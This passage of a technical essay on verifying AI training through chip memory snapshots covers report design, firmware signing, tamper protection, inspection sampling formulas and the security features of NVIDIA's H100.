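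A clock inside the chip could date the snapshots directly, provided the prover couldn't reset it. Carpent and colleagues describe how malware could otherwise delete an incriminating record, set the clock back, and let the device make a clean record for the same time.

### 7. Completeness

In ERASMUS, the verifier knows when each measurement was due, so it notices if one is missing. Random snapshots are not taken at set times, so each record needs a number from a counter that can only go up. If the verifier receives records 41 and 43, it knows that 42 is missing. The chip must also report the current value of the counter at each collection, or the company could delete the most recent records without leaving a gap.

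The counter has to keep its value when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues note that flash memory can do this but wears out if the chip writes to it too often, and that an attacker might cut the power in the middle of an update. They also suggest burning one fuse for each count, which is probably practical only for rare events. Snapshots would be rare enough, since a chip that takes one every ten days takes only about 180 in five years.

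The company might also cut the power whenever it detected a snapshot. The firmware should therefore raise the counter before it starts reading, so that an interrupted snapshot leaves a counter value with no hash. The verifier would then have to decide which interruptions to excuse. ERASMUS has the same problem if it lets a device abort a measurement to do urgent work, since malware could report every measurement as aborted.

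Snapshots should very rarely fail by accident. If 1,000 chips each crash once in a month, and each takes a 1.25-second snapshot every ten days on average, the expected number of crashes during snapshots that month is about 0.0015. Even a few failed snapshots would therefore give the verifier good reason to investigate, unless the snapshot procedure itself was causing the crashes.

Numbered records don't help if the company turns reporting off or uses chips that the verifier doesn't know about. To prevent the company from running workloads with reporting off, the firmware should run a workload only if it can take a snapshot and save the result. To account for every chip, the verifier needs a complete register of the company's chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that without one, a developer could report only some of its training activity, and they suggest checking which chips are connected to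 each other in a cluster.

### 8. Physical protection

All the other protections depend on circuits in the prover's own building. A laboratory might read the private key from the chip, disturb the power supply at the right instant to make the chip skip a signature check, or replace the memory with a device that returns false contents. The chip has to resist such attacks or show signs of them afterwards.

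### What the report would contain

These requirements suggest what a report should look like. The formula below is an illustrative reconstruction:

Report = Sign_AK(chip identity, nonce, counter, firmware hash, memory hash)

AK is the chip's private attestation key, and Sign_AK means the chip signs everything in the brackets with it. The five values are sent with the signature so the verifier can read them. For a snapshot taken at a random moment, the latest epoch ID would replace the nonce.

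| If the report lacked | the prover could |
|---|---|
| the chip identity | use one honest chip to answer for many, if the chips share a key |
| the nonce | resend a report from before the forbidden training began |
| the counter | delete incriminating reports without leaving a gap |
| the firmware hash | use old or altered firmware that hashes whatever the prover chooses |
| the memory hash | load any weights, since the report would cover only the chip and its firmware |
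| the signature | write the whole report itself |

The chip identity is partly redundant if each chip has its own key, because the verifier can look up which chip the key belongs to.

A close published relative is the record in ERASMUS. At time t, the device stores

M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

where H(mem_t) is a hash of its memory. MAC_K is a message authentication code, which works like a signature except that both sides use the same secret key K. That would be a problem between rival states, because a verifier that can check such a code can also forge one, and an accused state could say that it had. Signatures avoid this problem. Carpent and colleagues say that their scheme would also work with them, though each measurement would cost more.

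### Attested firmware and actual memory

Ordinary attestation includes a hash of the firmware but not of the memory. It can show that a chip loaded the approved firmware when it started on Monday. If the verifier wants to know which weights the chip held on Thursday, they have to assume that the firmware was still intact that day and that it read the memory accurately.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon address the first assumption. They note that attestation normally checks a device's code at a single moment, so malware can arrive after one check and delete itself before the next. Their system, RATA, adds a small circuit that records when the code last changed. The record is kept in protected memory that the attestation also covers, so the verifier can see how long the current code has been in place.

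A log of the last change would be useful for firmware, which rarely changes, but much less useful for weights that change with every update. It also wouldn't detect an attack that exploits a bug in the running firmware without changing its code. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon treat such attacks as a separate problem.

The second assumption depends on how well the approved firmware works. If a bug makes it skip part of the memory, the report will be false even though the firmware hash and the signature are correct. O'Gara and colleagues likewise argue that the output of a secure chip that only does cryptography can't be trusted if someone has corrupted the input.

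Before a verifier relies on a firmware hash, someone has to examine the firmware's code and confirm that it reads all of the memory. For VRASED, researchers mathematically proved that the device computes its measurement correctly and that software can't alter the memory during the measurement. But VRASED's processors have a single core and about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, roughly a millionth of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Proving the same for an accelerator would take much more work.

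### The chipmaker, the firmware's author and the factory

A prover wouldn't need to attack the chip if it had help from whoever signs the firmware or certifies chip identities. Whoever holds the firmware signing keys can approve a version that skips snapshots on a secret command. Shavit raises the possibility that the chipmaker, which normally writes the firmware, could conspire with the prover to do this. A chipmaker that certifies identities could also issue one for a chip that doesn't exist. The prover could then run a program that sends reports that show nothing suspicious under that identity, while an unregistered chip did the training.

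A regulator checking a domestic company can also inspect the chipmaker, and fine it if necessary. Checks between states are harder, because the chipmaker's government might order it to help one side. The verifier will worry about firmware that hides training if the chipmaker is in the prover's country, and the prover will worry about firmware that spies if the chipmaker is in the verifier's country. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply of AI chips, so a rival of the United States would probably have to worry about spying.

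A chip usually gets its identity at the factory. If a machine there creates the keys and copies them onto the chips, anyone who can read the machine's output can imitate all of those chips. Encrypting the output helps only partly, because the encryption keys need a secure origin too. According to the RFC Editor's document, this eventually requires some physical protection, even if only a locked door. If each chip creates its own key, nobody has to keep the public half secret, but a dishonest worker could still register a different public key and keep its private half.

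The factory could also add a hidden circuit that sends the firmware false memory contents. O'Gara and colleagues say that as large chips become more complex, such circuits get harder to find, but attackers also have more trouble locating the security features they want to alter.

### Open designs and joint signatures

If the root of trust's design is public, each side can have its own experts check it for backdoors. The OpenTitan and Caliptra designs are both public. Caliptra's design includes the circuit description and the firmware, and chip designers are supposed to use it unchanged. CHIPS Alliance (2025) names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners in Caliptra, but being a partner doesn't mean a company has put Caliptra in its AI chips.

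An open design doesn't show that the factory built what the designers published. The Caliptra specification doesn't cover how each company lays out the circuit on its own chip, security during manufacture, or attacks that involve opening the chip's package. Caliptra does store each chip's secret seed in scrambled form, partly to protect against a malicious manufacturer.

Caliptra would therefore help mainly with identity, firmware control and attestation. It measures the code and settings that a chip starts with, but it does not take snapshots of the HBM. A chipmaker would have to add firmware to take them, and the verifier's experts would need to see that firmware too.

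Requiring several signatures on firmware would reduce the chipmaker's power. Caliptra can already require both the manufacturer and the owner to sign. This protects the owner against unwanted updates, but it doesn't help a verifier if the two signers conspire. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the reporting mechanism unless several countries had approved it. This would prevent the chipmaker and the prover from removing the snapshots by themselves, and the verifier from adding spying features by itself.

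However, any signer could block an urgent security fix, perhaps because it was exploiting the flaw. Requiring only three of five signatures, for example, would make deadlock less likely, but three of the parties could then act against the other two. Each signer would also need to compile the published code itself and check that the result exactly matches the file it is asked to sign.

Existing designs would also have to handle ownership differently. OpenTitan gives the chip's owner an identity separate from the maker's, and the owner manages the root key for that identity. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* procedure, the previous owner or the maker signs the new owner's keys. Normally this gives customers control over hardware they have bought. In memory reporting, however, the customer is the prover, so the verifier would have to rely on the maker's identity for the chip or have a say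 in any change to the owner's keys.

### How much of the chip must a secure processor see?

The chip could run its reporting code in a TEE or on a small separate processor. O'Gara and colleagues ask how much of the chip's state such a processor would need to read to identify the kind of work the chip was doing, and leave the question open. Performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses and arithmetic operations, might be enough, or the processor might need to read the memory that programs are using. Giving the processor more access increases the risk of a leak and creates more ways to attack it.

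For memory reports, the firmware must at least be able to read the weights, because it has to hash them. Performance counters could still help the verifier choose which snapshots to examine, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the counters on today's chips, so a secure version would have to prevent users from resetting them.

A program that can read all of the memory may not be able to send all of it out. A simple hashing program has a tiny output and never has to interpret the memory. A program that searches for the weights would be longer, so it would probably contain more bugs, and the prover could design its data to exploit them. Hashing the whole memory and leaving the interpretation to the trusted cluster is therefore more secure, although it requires more storage.

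The snapshot would still leave out data held in the small caches and registers close to the processor's arithmetic units. These are too small to hide a large shard, but they may contain the newest version of some weights. The firmware would have to write those weights back to the HBM before hashing, or the snapshot could again mix old weights with new ones.

### What a report could reveal

Although a verifier can't reverse a hash, it can use the hash to test a guess about the data. If it suspects a company is using a particular public model, it can hash that model's shards in the likely formats and look for a match. Identical hashes also reveal information. Suppose the reports cover only the weights, and 1,000 chips doing inference return ten different hashes, each a hundred times. The verifier can infer that the company has split its model across ten chips, which gives a rough idea of the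 model's size. When the hashes change, it knows the company has switched to a new version.

The chip can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string, to the memory contents before hashing them. It gives the salt to the prover along with the copy of the memory. Identical memories then produce different hashes, and the verifier can't test a guess without the salt. The prover still can't substitute another copy later. But the verifier can no longer check inference by comparing the report with the approved model's known hash. For that check, the prover would have to hand over the salt or have the trusted cluster make the comparison.

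The other fields can also be sensitive. An attacker may be able to use the firmware version to choose which weaknesses to try, and the chip identities reveal how many chips the prover has. A device can prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, and the RFC Editor's document mentions one method, called Direct Anonymous Attestation. But a verifier that can't tell chips apart can't easily notice that one has stopped reporting. Encrypting the reports and limiting who can read them would be simpler. Before sending anything, the chip could also require the verifier's server to attest to the software it runs.

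The prover may still worry that the firmware, which can read all the prover's secrets, will hide some of them in the salts or signatures. In the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, 10,000 reports a day would each contain 32 random-looking bytes, which together could hide at most 320 kilobytes a day. At that rate, leaking an 800-gigabyte model would take about 6,800 years, but an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes and could leak within a day. The prover could reduce the risk by supplying part of the randomness for the salts and requiring a signature method that uses none.

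Distrust of this kind has contributed to the failure of a government chip before. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telephones, with a built-in way for authorised agencies to listen to calls. O'Gara and colleagues attribute its failure to public concern about privacy and to technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks.

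## How much tamper protection is enough, and against whom?

A memory report is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection against an owner with tools and time. No chip can resist every attacker, so the verifier has to decide which attacks the chip must withstand, which need only leave evidence, and how often inspectors should inspect the chip.

### Three kinds of owner

Ansari criticises the governance literature for treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. He sorts attackers into three tiers by the attacks they could realistically carry out, but gives no budgets for the tiers.

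Ansari's lowest tier is companies that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. He expects them to mainly attack the chip's logic, for example by changing the firmware where secure boot is weak or restructuring their workloads to fool a classifier. He thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with this.

A large AI company could afford much more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Commercial laboratories already edit the circuits of finished chips to help designers debug prototypes. The law probably deters such a company more than the cost does, since its engineers would have to keep the work secret and its managers would risk prosecution. Many developers would also need an accomplice. Epoch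 AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, whose customers don't get unsupervised physical access to the chips.

The middle tier is well-funded groups outside any government, working from a country that tolerates them. Ansari thinks they could buy the tools for two physical attacks, power analysis and voltage glitching. In power analysis, the attacker works out a chip's secret key from small changes in its power draw or radio emissions while it uses the key. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the power supply to make the chip skip a check. Such a group could spend as long as it liked on each chip, and inspectors would probably never visit, so the verifier would depend almost entirely on the chip's own resistance to tampering.

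States are the highest tier of attacker, because they have specialised laboratories for taking semiconductors apart. Their engineers can strip the package off a chip, put probes on its internal wiring, or cut and rejoin wires with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that even a state could not do this to thousands of chips. He worries more about a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture, since it would be in every chip in a production run. An enclosure would not protect against such a backdoor.

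In all three tiers, a prover who owns the chips has far more time than most attackers of secure hardware. The prover can practise on spare chips for a year, whereas a thief who steals a payment terminal has to finish before the bank cancels its keys.

### Coatings, meshes and seals

The simplest protection is a coating of hard, opaque resin, which hides the circuit and tends to tear parts off when someone removes it. An attacker with the right chemicals and enough practice may still remove it without damaging the circuit, so a coating mostly just delays an attack.

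A manufacturer can wrap the device in a conductive mesh, a film of fine wires, and add a small circuit that continuously measures the wires' resistance. If a drill cuts a wire, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys. The first generation of security enclosures worked this way, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The circuit has to keep running when the device is unplugged, so it needs a battery.

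A newer type of enclosure generates a key from its own physical properties. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which is a set of tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes a foil with two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. It works in four steps:

1. When the device starts, a circuit measures the capacitance (ability to store charge) between the electrodes, which differs slightly from one foil to the next.
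2. Error correction turns the noisy measurements into the same key each time.
3. The device uses this key to decrypt its other secrets.
4. If someone has drilled through the foil, the capacitances have changed, so the device computes the wrong key and cannot decrypt anything.

Deriving the key from measurements of the foil protects the device while it is switched off, without a battery. Replacing damaged foil doesn't help the attacker, because the new foil produces a different key. But temperature also changes the measurements. More error correction lets the device start in a hot room, but may make it miss a small hole. Once the device is running, the secrets are already in its memory, so it needs faster sensors to catch an attack.

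Other sensors can detect light inside the case, unusual temperatures or an abnormal supply voltage, and trigger the same erasure. Erasure suits memory reporting because a chip that has lost its private key can't sign reports, so the verifier can treat it as a missing chip. But it should leave the stored hashes intact, or a prover could trigger it on purpose to destroy incriminating records.

Seals are the cheapest option. A seal with only a number on it is easy to copy, so inspectors can also photograph a random pattern in the seal, such as fine scratches, and check that it matches at the next visit. Repairs also break seals. If technicians had to open the housing of 2% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster for repairs each year, they would break 2,000 seals, and inspectors would have to watch those repairs or examine the chips afterwards.

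### What security certificates cover

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, and its current text is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four levels. The table combines the physical requirements from Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* (a certification consultancy's summary) and AMD's *Physical Security*.

| Level | Physical protection |
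|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Detection of tampering and an automatic response; any seals must have unique numbers; protection or testing against abnormal operating conditions |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure; protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

The IBM 4770 is one device at the highest level. It is a card that fits inside a server and performs cryptography for uses such as financial transactions. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes a purpose-built chip on a card designed for the highest certification level. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives it an overall rating of Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, all validations under that version moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. The card is as hard to open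 as before, but a buyer who needs a current certificate can't rely on this one.

The 4770 shows that companies can build and sell a strong enclosure, but not that the enclosure would stop a state that owned the card. Laboratories certify a module by testing it against a set of requirements, so the certificate doesn't establish how long the card would withstand an open-ended attack.

A bank also wants its card to work and will keep it in a guarded room. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) similarly calls for accelerators that protect AI models even under physical attack, but it adds shielded racks and entrances that stop intruders from following staff inside. In memory reporting, the party suspected of tampering would employ the guards, so they could not be relied on to stop it.

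### Why an accelerator is harder to enclose

A cryptographic card can work inside an almost completely closed box, but an accelerator can't, because it produces much more heat and exchanges much more data. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, nearly all of which turns into heat that has to leave through a heat sink or a liquid-cooled metal plate. It can also exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and these fast links as obstacles, since both have to cross the wall of the enclosure. Each crossing leaves a gap that the mesh has to cover in some other way.

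Heat is also a problem for enclosures that generate a key. An accelerator warms up quickly under load and cools when idle, which changes the capacitance of a foil around it. The designer would have to make the enclosure tolerate larger changes in capacitance, so it might miss smaller holes in the foil.

False alarms would also be a problem. If 0.1% of enclosures wrongly detected tampering each year, a 100,000-chip cluster would lose the keys of 100 chips a year, and each loss would look to the verifier like a possible attack, so an owner would push for a less sensitive alarm.

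*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that designers could adapt the tamper protection used in cryptographic cards to accelerators if they solved the problems of shape and heat. One enclosure could hold several accelerators, so fewer fast links would have to cross its wall. But a fault in the enclosure would affect all of them, and technicians couldn't replace one chip without opening the enclosure around the rest.

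### Should a chip resist any owner?

The most ambitious position is that AI chips should protect themselves from whoever owns them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design, known as FlexHEG, in which each AI chip and its memory would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. It could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. The detection system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

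O'Gara and colleagues also prefer prevention. They think inspections and video surveillance would help, but that there is a limit to how thorough inspections can be. If the hardware prevented tampering, the verifier would have less need to trust everyone with access to the building.

Shavit relies instead on inspectors to find the damage an attack leaves. He thinks remote reports alone might deter most provers, and that physical inspections are needed for those willing to attack the hardware.

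Ansari agrees about states but sets a different standard for each tier. For companies and non-state groups, tampering should cost more than complying. For states, tampering should leave evidence that someone can find later by inspecting, cutting a chip open to examine its layers, or spotting inconsistencies in the chip registry. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does not try to make cheating physically impossible.

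Tamper evidence works only if someone can inspect the chips, so it is useful under a treaty that opens a state's declared data centers, but not against a criminal group that won't let anyone in.

The choice between these positions also depends on how quickly the verifier needs to act. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends tamper evidence for cases where inspectors have access and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately. An inspector who finds a damaged chip three weeks after a forbidden run can show that the owner cheated, but the owner already has the model and can copy it. The comparison with the IAEA is weaker here because uranium, unlike a model, can't be copied. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to catch a run before it finishes could lower the detection threshold and sample chips continuously.

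Tamper evidence also deters only an owner that wants to appear compliant. A state that has decided to leave the treaty openly won't care what the inspectors find. An enclosure that destroyed the chip when opened would hinder that state somewhat, though it could keep running the chips unopened if the firmware allowed it.

The FlexHEG proposals also include inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that existing tamper protection may not be good enough for high-stakes international agreements, and that it is much harder to prove secure mathematically than other components are. The paper calls for a joint effort to design better protection, followed by active oversight to catch owners who tamper with chips inside known data centers. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, but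 argue that greater physical access can often substitute for better technology.

For an agreement between states, Ansari's standard therefore looks more attainable than a chip that no owner can defeat, but it works only if tampering leaves evidence.

### Does tampering leave marks?

Shavit's claim that most attacks leave damage an inspector can find is plausible for attacks on the internal wiring, because the attacker has to remove part of the package. Restoring it well enough to fool a careful inspector would be very hard.

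The construction of a modern accelerator also makes tampering harder. The processor and its HBM usually sit side by side on a thin base of silicon, joined by thousands of tiny connections. To replace the memory with a device that returns false contents, an attacker would have to detach and remake those connections without damaging the rest.

Power analysis measures a chip's power draw or radio emissions, which need not alter the chip. Voltage glitching may require adding wires to the circuit board or removing components from it, but the chip can stay intact, and the prover could move it to an unmodified board before the inspection. So two of the attacks that Ansari considers possible for a non-state group may leave no trace on the chip for an inspector to find.

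The design of the report can make these attacks less useful. Suppose a company extracts a chip's key by power analysis and uses it to sign false reports. The chip still takes snapshots and stores their hashes, and an inspector who reads its memory will see that the hashes don't match the reports. To avoid this, the company also has to stop the snapshots, perhaps by glitching the chip every time it starts so that it runs altered firmware. It would need glitching equipment next to every chip in the run, and an unannounced visit might find that equipment.

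Designers can also make the key harder to extract by limiting how often the chip signs. Power analysis often requires measurements from many signatures, and although the chip signs snapshots only rarely, without a limit the prover could request thousands of extra attestations. Signature circuits that leak less information and sensors that detect abnormal voltage would also help. Ansari warns that such defences take up space on the chip, and doubts they would fit in some proposed security circuits of only about 40,000 transistors.

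A sensible division would be for the chip to resist attacks that leave no marks, and for inspectors to look for the rest.

The semiconductor industry already has several ways to look inside a package, mostly for finding manufacturing faults:

- Optical microscopes show scratches, residue and disturbed seals on the surface.
- X-ray imaging shows solder joints and larger wiring, and a three-dimensional scan can separate the layers. Tightly packed metal makes the pictures hard to interpret, and the smallest wires are too fine for ordinary machines.
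- Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound through the package to find gaps between layers that should be bonded together.
- Infrared microscopes can see through silicon, so they can show parts of the circuit from the back.
- Electrical tests compare a chip's timing, resistance and power draw with earlier measurements of the same chip.
- Cutting through the package or removing its layers one by one shows the most detail but destroys the chip.

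Most of these methods work best with a reference, so the verifier should scan the chips at the factory or on delivery. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how often these methods would find an alteration that a skilled laboratory had tried to hide in a package like the H100's, so Shavit's claim is a reasonable engineering judgement with little direct evidence.

### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

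In Shavit's scheme, an inspector visits the data center or has the chip sent to a neutral site. The inspector first checks the chip's serial number against the register to confirm that the prover still owns it, then reads the stored hashes and examines the chip for tampering.

Shavit gives this formula for the number of randomly chosen chips to inspect:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

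- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of catching the run that the verifier wants.
- H is the size of a forbidden run, in operations.
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

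To finish in T days, the run needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a fraction H/(aTC) of the prover's stock. A chip in the run takes at least one snapshot during the monitoring period with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). Multiplying this probability by the fraction gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip is incriminating. The logarithms then give the number of chips the verifier must check to reduce the chance of finding no incriminating chip to 1 − p. The last factor spreads the inspections over the monitoring periods in a longer run.

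A prover with 100,000 H100s might attempt a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Each H100 performs about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so a 30-day run needs about 3,820 of them, or 3.8% of the prover's chips. If each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day on average, about 95% of the chips used in the run will have taken at least one within 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of incriminating the prover, and the verifier has to inspect about 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run.

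That comes to about 758 a year. The table in Shavit's paper gives 771, apparently because it replaces ln(1 − x) with −x, a close approximation when x is small. For a 99% chance of detection, the monthly number doubles to about 125.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. To catch runs that only just exceed a legal limit, the verifier would have to set H well below that excess and inspect more chips.

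The prover gains little from changing the length of the run. If it trained for 300 days on a tenth as many chips, the verifier would sample them ten times, and the chance of detection would fall only from 90% to 89.6%. Shavit finds that this strategy reduces the chance by less than 5% across the cases he tests. If the prover instead trained for three days on ten times as many chips, only about 26% of them would take a snapshot, but the larger number of chips would raise the chance of detection above 99%.

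The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an incriminating chip. If the prover has tampered with every chip in the run to stop the snapshots, the verifier has to find the damage instead. In the same example, an inspector who spots it half the time would need to inspect about 120 chips a month, and one who spots it a tenth of the time would need about 600. Inspecting more chips can therefore make up for scanning methods that are far from perfect, but it won't help if an attack leaves no mark.

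### Inspecting the world's chips

A state could split a forbidden run among several companies so that each contributed only a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes that an international verifier treat all the world's chips as a single stock. In 2023 he estimated that this would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 operations. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the verifier would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

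Newer figures change the result considerably. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. The 20 million figure is the better one to use here, because a prover could hide a run on chips it claimed not to have installed. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out that developers often keep these figures secret, so the true record may be higher.

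The table uses Shavit's formula with the same 90% chance of detection, 30-day run and snapshot rate. It also includes OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

| Stock of chips, in H100 equivalents | Size of run, in operations | Inspections a month | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 1.74 million | 5 × 10^26 | 21 | 250 |
| OpenAI's, 1.74 million | 9.9 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 13,400 |
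| The world's, 20 million | 5 × 10^26 | 250 | 3,040 |
| The world's, 20 million | 9.9 × 10^24 | 12,700 | 154,000 |

If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, three or four inspectors could check enough to catch a training run as large as Grok 4's anywhere in the world. Travel and languages alone would require more people than that. If the verifier still employed 232 inspectors, each would have only about 13 chips a year and could spend weeks on slow scans of a single chip, which would be impossible at four chips per working day. The verifier could even cut the sampled chips open, since this would destroy only about one in 6,600 of the world's stock each year.

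Detecting smaller training runs requires far more inspections. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations is about a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's, and finding one requires inspecting about 50 times as many chips. If that much computation became enough to train a dangerous model, the verifier would need 154 inspectors, and they would have much less time for each chip.

These figures are rough because most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its totals don't subtract retired chips. The world's stock of AI chips also tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, a run the size of Grok 4's will require about 9,200 inspections a year.

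The forbidden run might also use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in Shavit's calculation. The run would then need about half as many chips, so the verifier would have to inspect about twice as many. But Shavit assumes every chip works at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of that, so they use more chips and are easier to catch.

Chips also differ in speed, and a prover would probably train on its fastest ones, which could be a small part of its stock. The verifier should therefore make each chip's chance of inspection proportional to its computing power, so that a chip five times as fast as an H100 is five times as likely to be inspected.

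All the figures are for a future system in which every chip is on the register and can take snapshots. The chips in Epoch AI's count were not built to take snapshots.

### Unique keys and shared keys

Sampling works because a forbidden run needs many chips, and the prover has to attack each one. This is only true if every chip has its own key.

Suppose a state's laboratory can extract one chip's private key per day. It would need more than ten years to extract the keys from the roughly 3,820 chips in the 30-day run, and over 500 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take about 193,000 H100s. The state could build more laboratories, but every chip it opened would add to the number that an inspector might find damaged.

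If all the chips shared one key, the laboratory would need only one day and would damage only one chip. A verifier who inspected 62 of 100,000 chips would have about a 0.06% chance of picking that chip each month. The prover could avoid even that risk by taking the key from a chip bought secretly or reported as broken.

Keys shared by smaller groups of chips are also a problem. If every 1,000 chips shared a key, the prover could cover the 3,820-chip run by extracting four keys. Similarly, if one processor signs reports for all eight accelerators in a server, extracting its key would let the prover falsify all eight accelerators' reports.

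Unique keys also limit the damage after an attack. If the verifier learns that someone has extracted a chip's key, it can remove that key from the register and lose reports from only one chip. Removing a shared key would also invalidate honest owners' reports.

Unique keys don't help if the maker derived them all from one master secret and someone obtains that secret. They also don't protect against a design flaw. If a bug let ordinary software read a chip's private key, a prover could extract every key in the cluster by running the same program on each chip, without opening any of them.

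## What security features do current AI chips have?

Each NVIDIA H100 has its own secret key, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and lets a remote party check which firmware it is running. NVIDIA built these features for confidential computing, so that a hospital, for example, could rent an H100 from a cloud company without letting the company read the hospital's patient records.

The cloud company resembles the prover in memory reporting because it physically controls the chip and might want to get around the chip's protections. But NVIDIA's design assumes that the customer who chooses the programs is honest, whereas in memory reporting the prover may both run the machine and choose the programs.

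NVIDIA has published overviews of the design but few details. The fullest account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the host and an H100, then compared the recordings with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Most of the chip's firmware is closed, so parts of their account are inference.

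### The processors that guard the H100

The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit, as NVIDIA still calls its accelerators). Besides the thousands of arithmetic units that do the work of training, it contains several small processors that run only NVIDIA's firmware:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware of the processor that manages the chip.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) is that manager. It sets up the chip, allocates its resources and exchanges encrypted commands with the driver on the host.
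- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected part of the memory, produces attestation reports and erases memory that a program no longer needs.
- Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU's memory, and encrypt whatever leaves the protected part.

NVIDIA's own descriptions conflict on which component handles attestation. A company talk in 2023 assigned it to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues point out that both are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference doesn't matter to a customer. A verifier's experts, however, would need to know which firmware to examine.

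Secure boot runs through these processors in order. Some boards carry a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP starts. The FSP's read-only code also checks it. The driver then places two firmware files for the GSP in the host's memory and tells the FSP where to find them. The FSP copies the first file and verifies NVIDIA's signature on it. This firmware then loads and verifies the second file, which is much larger.

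NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with its driver, so the machine's owner could try to supply an altered version. The signature checks prevent this. According to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. The white paper lists rollback to older signed versions among the attacks the design should withstand.

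### The fused key and the certificate chain

NVIDIA burns a different Device Identity Key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2 can read it.

The chip signs its reports with a second key, the Attestation Key, which it derives from the fused secret and measurements (hashes) of its firmware. OpenTitan's design similarly ties keys to start-up code.

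Five certificates connect the Attestation Key to NVIDIA:

1. The Attestation Certificate contains the public half of the Attestation Key. The chip signs it with the Device Identity Key.
2. The Device Identity Certificate identifies the individual GPU. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
3. The Provisioner Certificate belongs to that authority.
4. The Model Certificate comes next in the chain.
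5. The Root Certificate belongs to NVIDIA's top authority, which signs it for itself.

A verifier that trusts the Root Certificate can follow the signatures down to an individual chip. This is close to what a memory report needs to identify the chip it came from.

### The protected memory region

Normally, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers (small storage locations that hold its settings) over PCIe, which connects the host to the GPU. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks most of this access.

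The firewall covers the Compute Protected Region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Data in the region is unencrypted, so the arithmetic units can use it at full speed. Once a unit has accessed the region, the hardware blocks it from accessing memory outside the region so that it can't leak the data. Only engines that encrypt their output can send data out of the region. Before another customer uses the GPU, SEC2 wipes the memory and deletes the keys that protected the previous customer's data.

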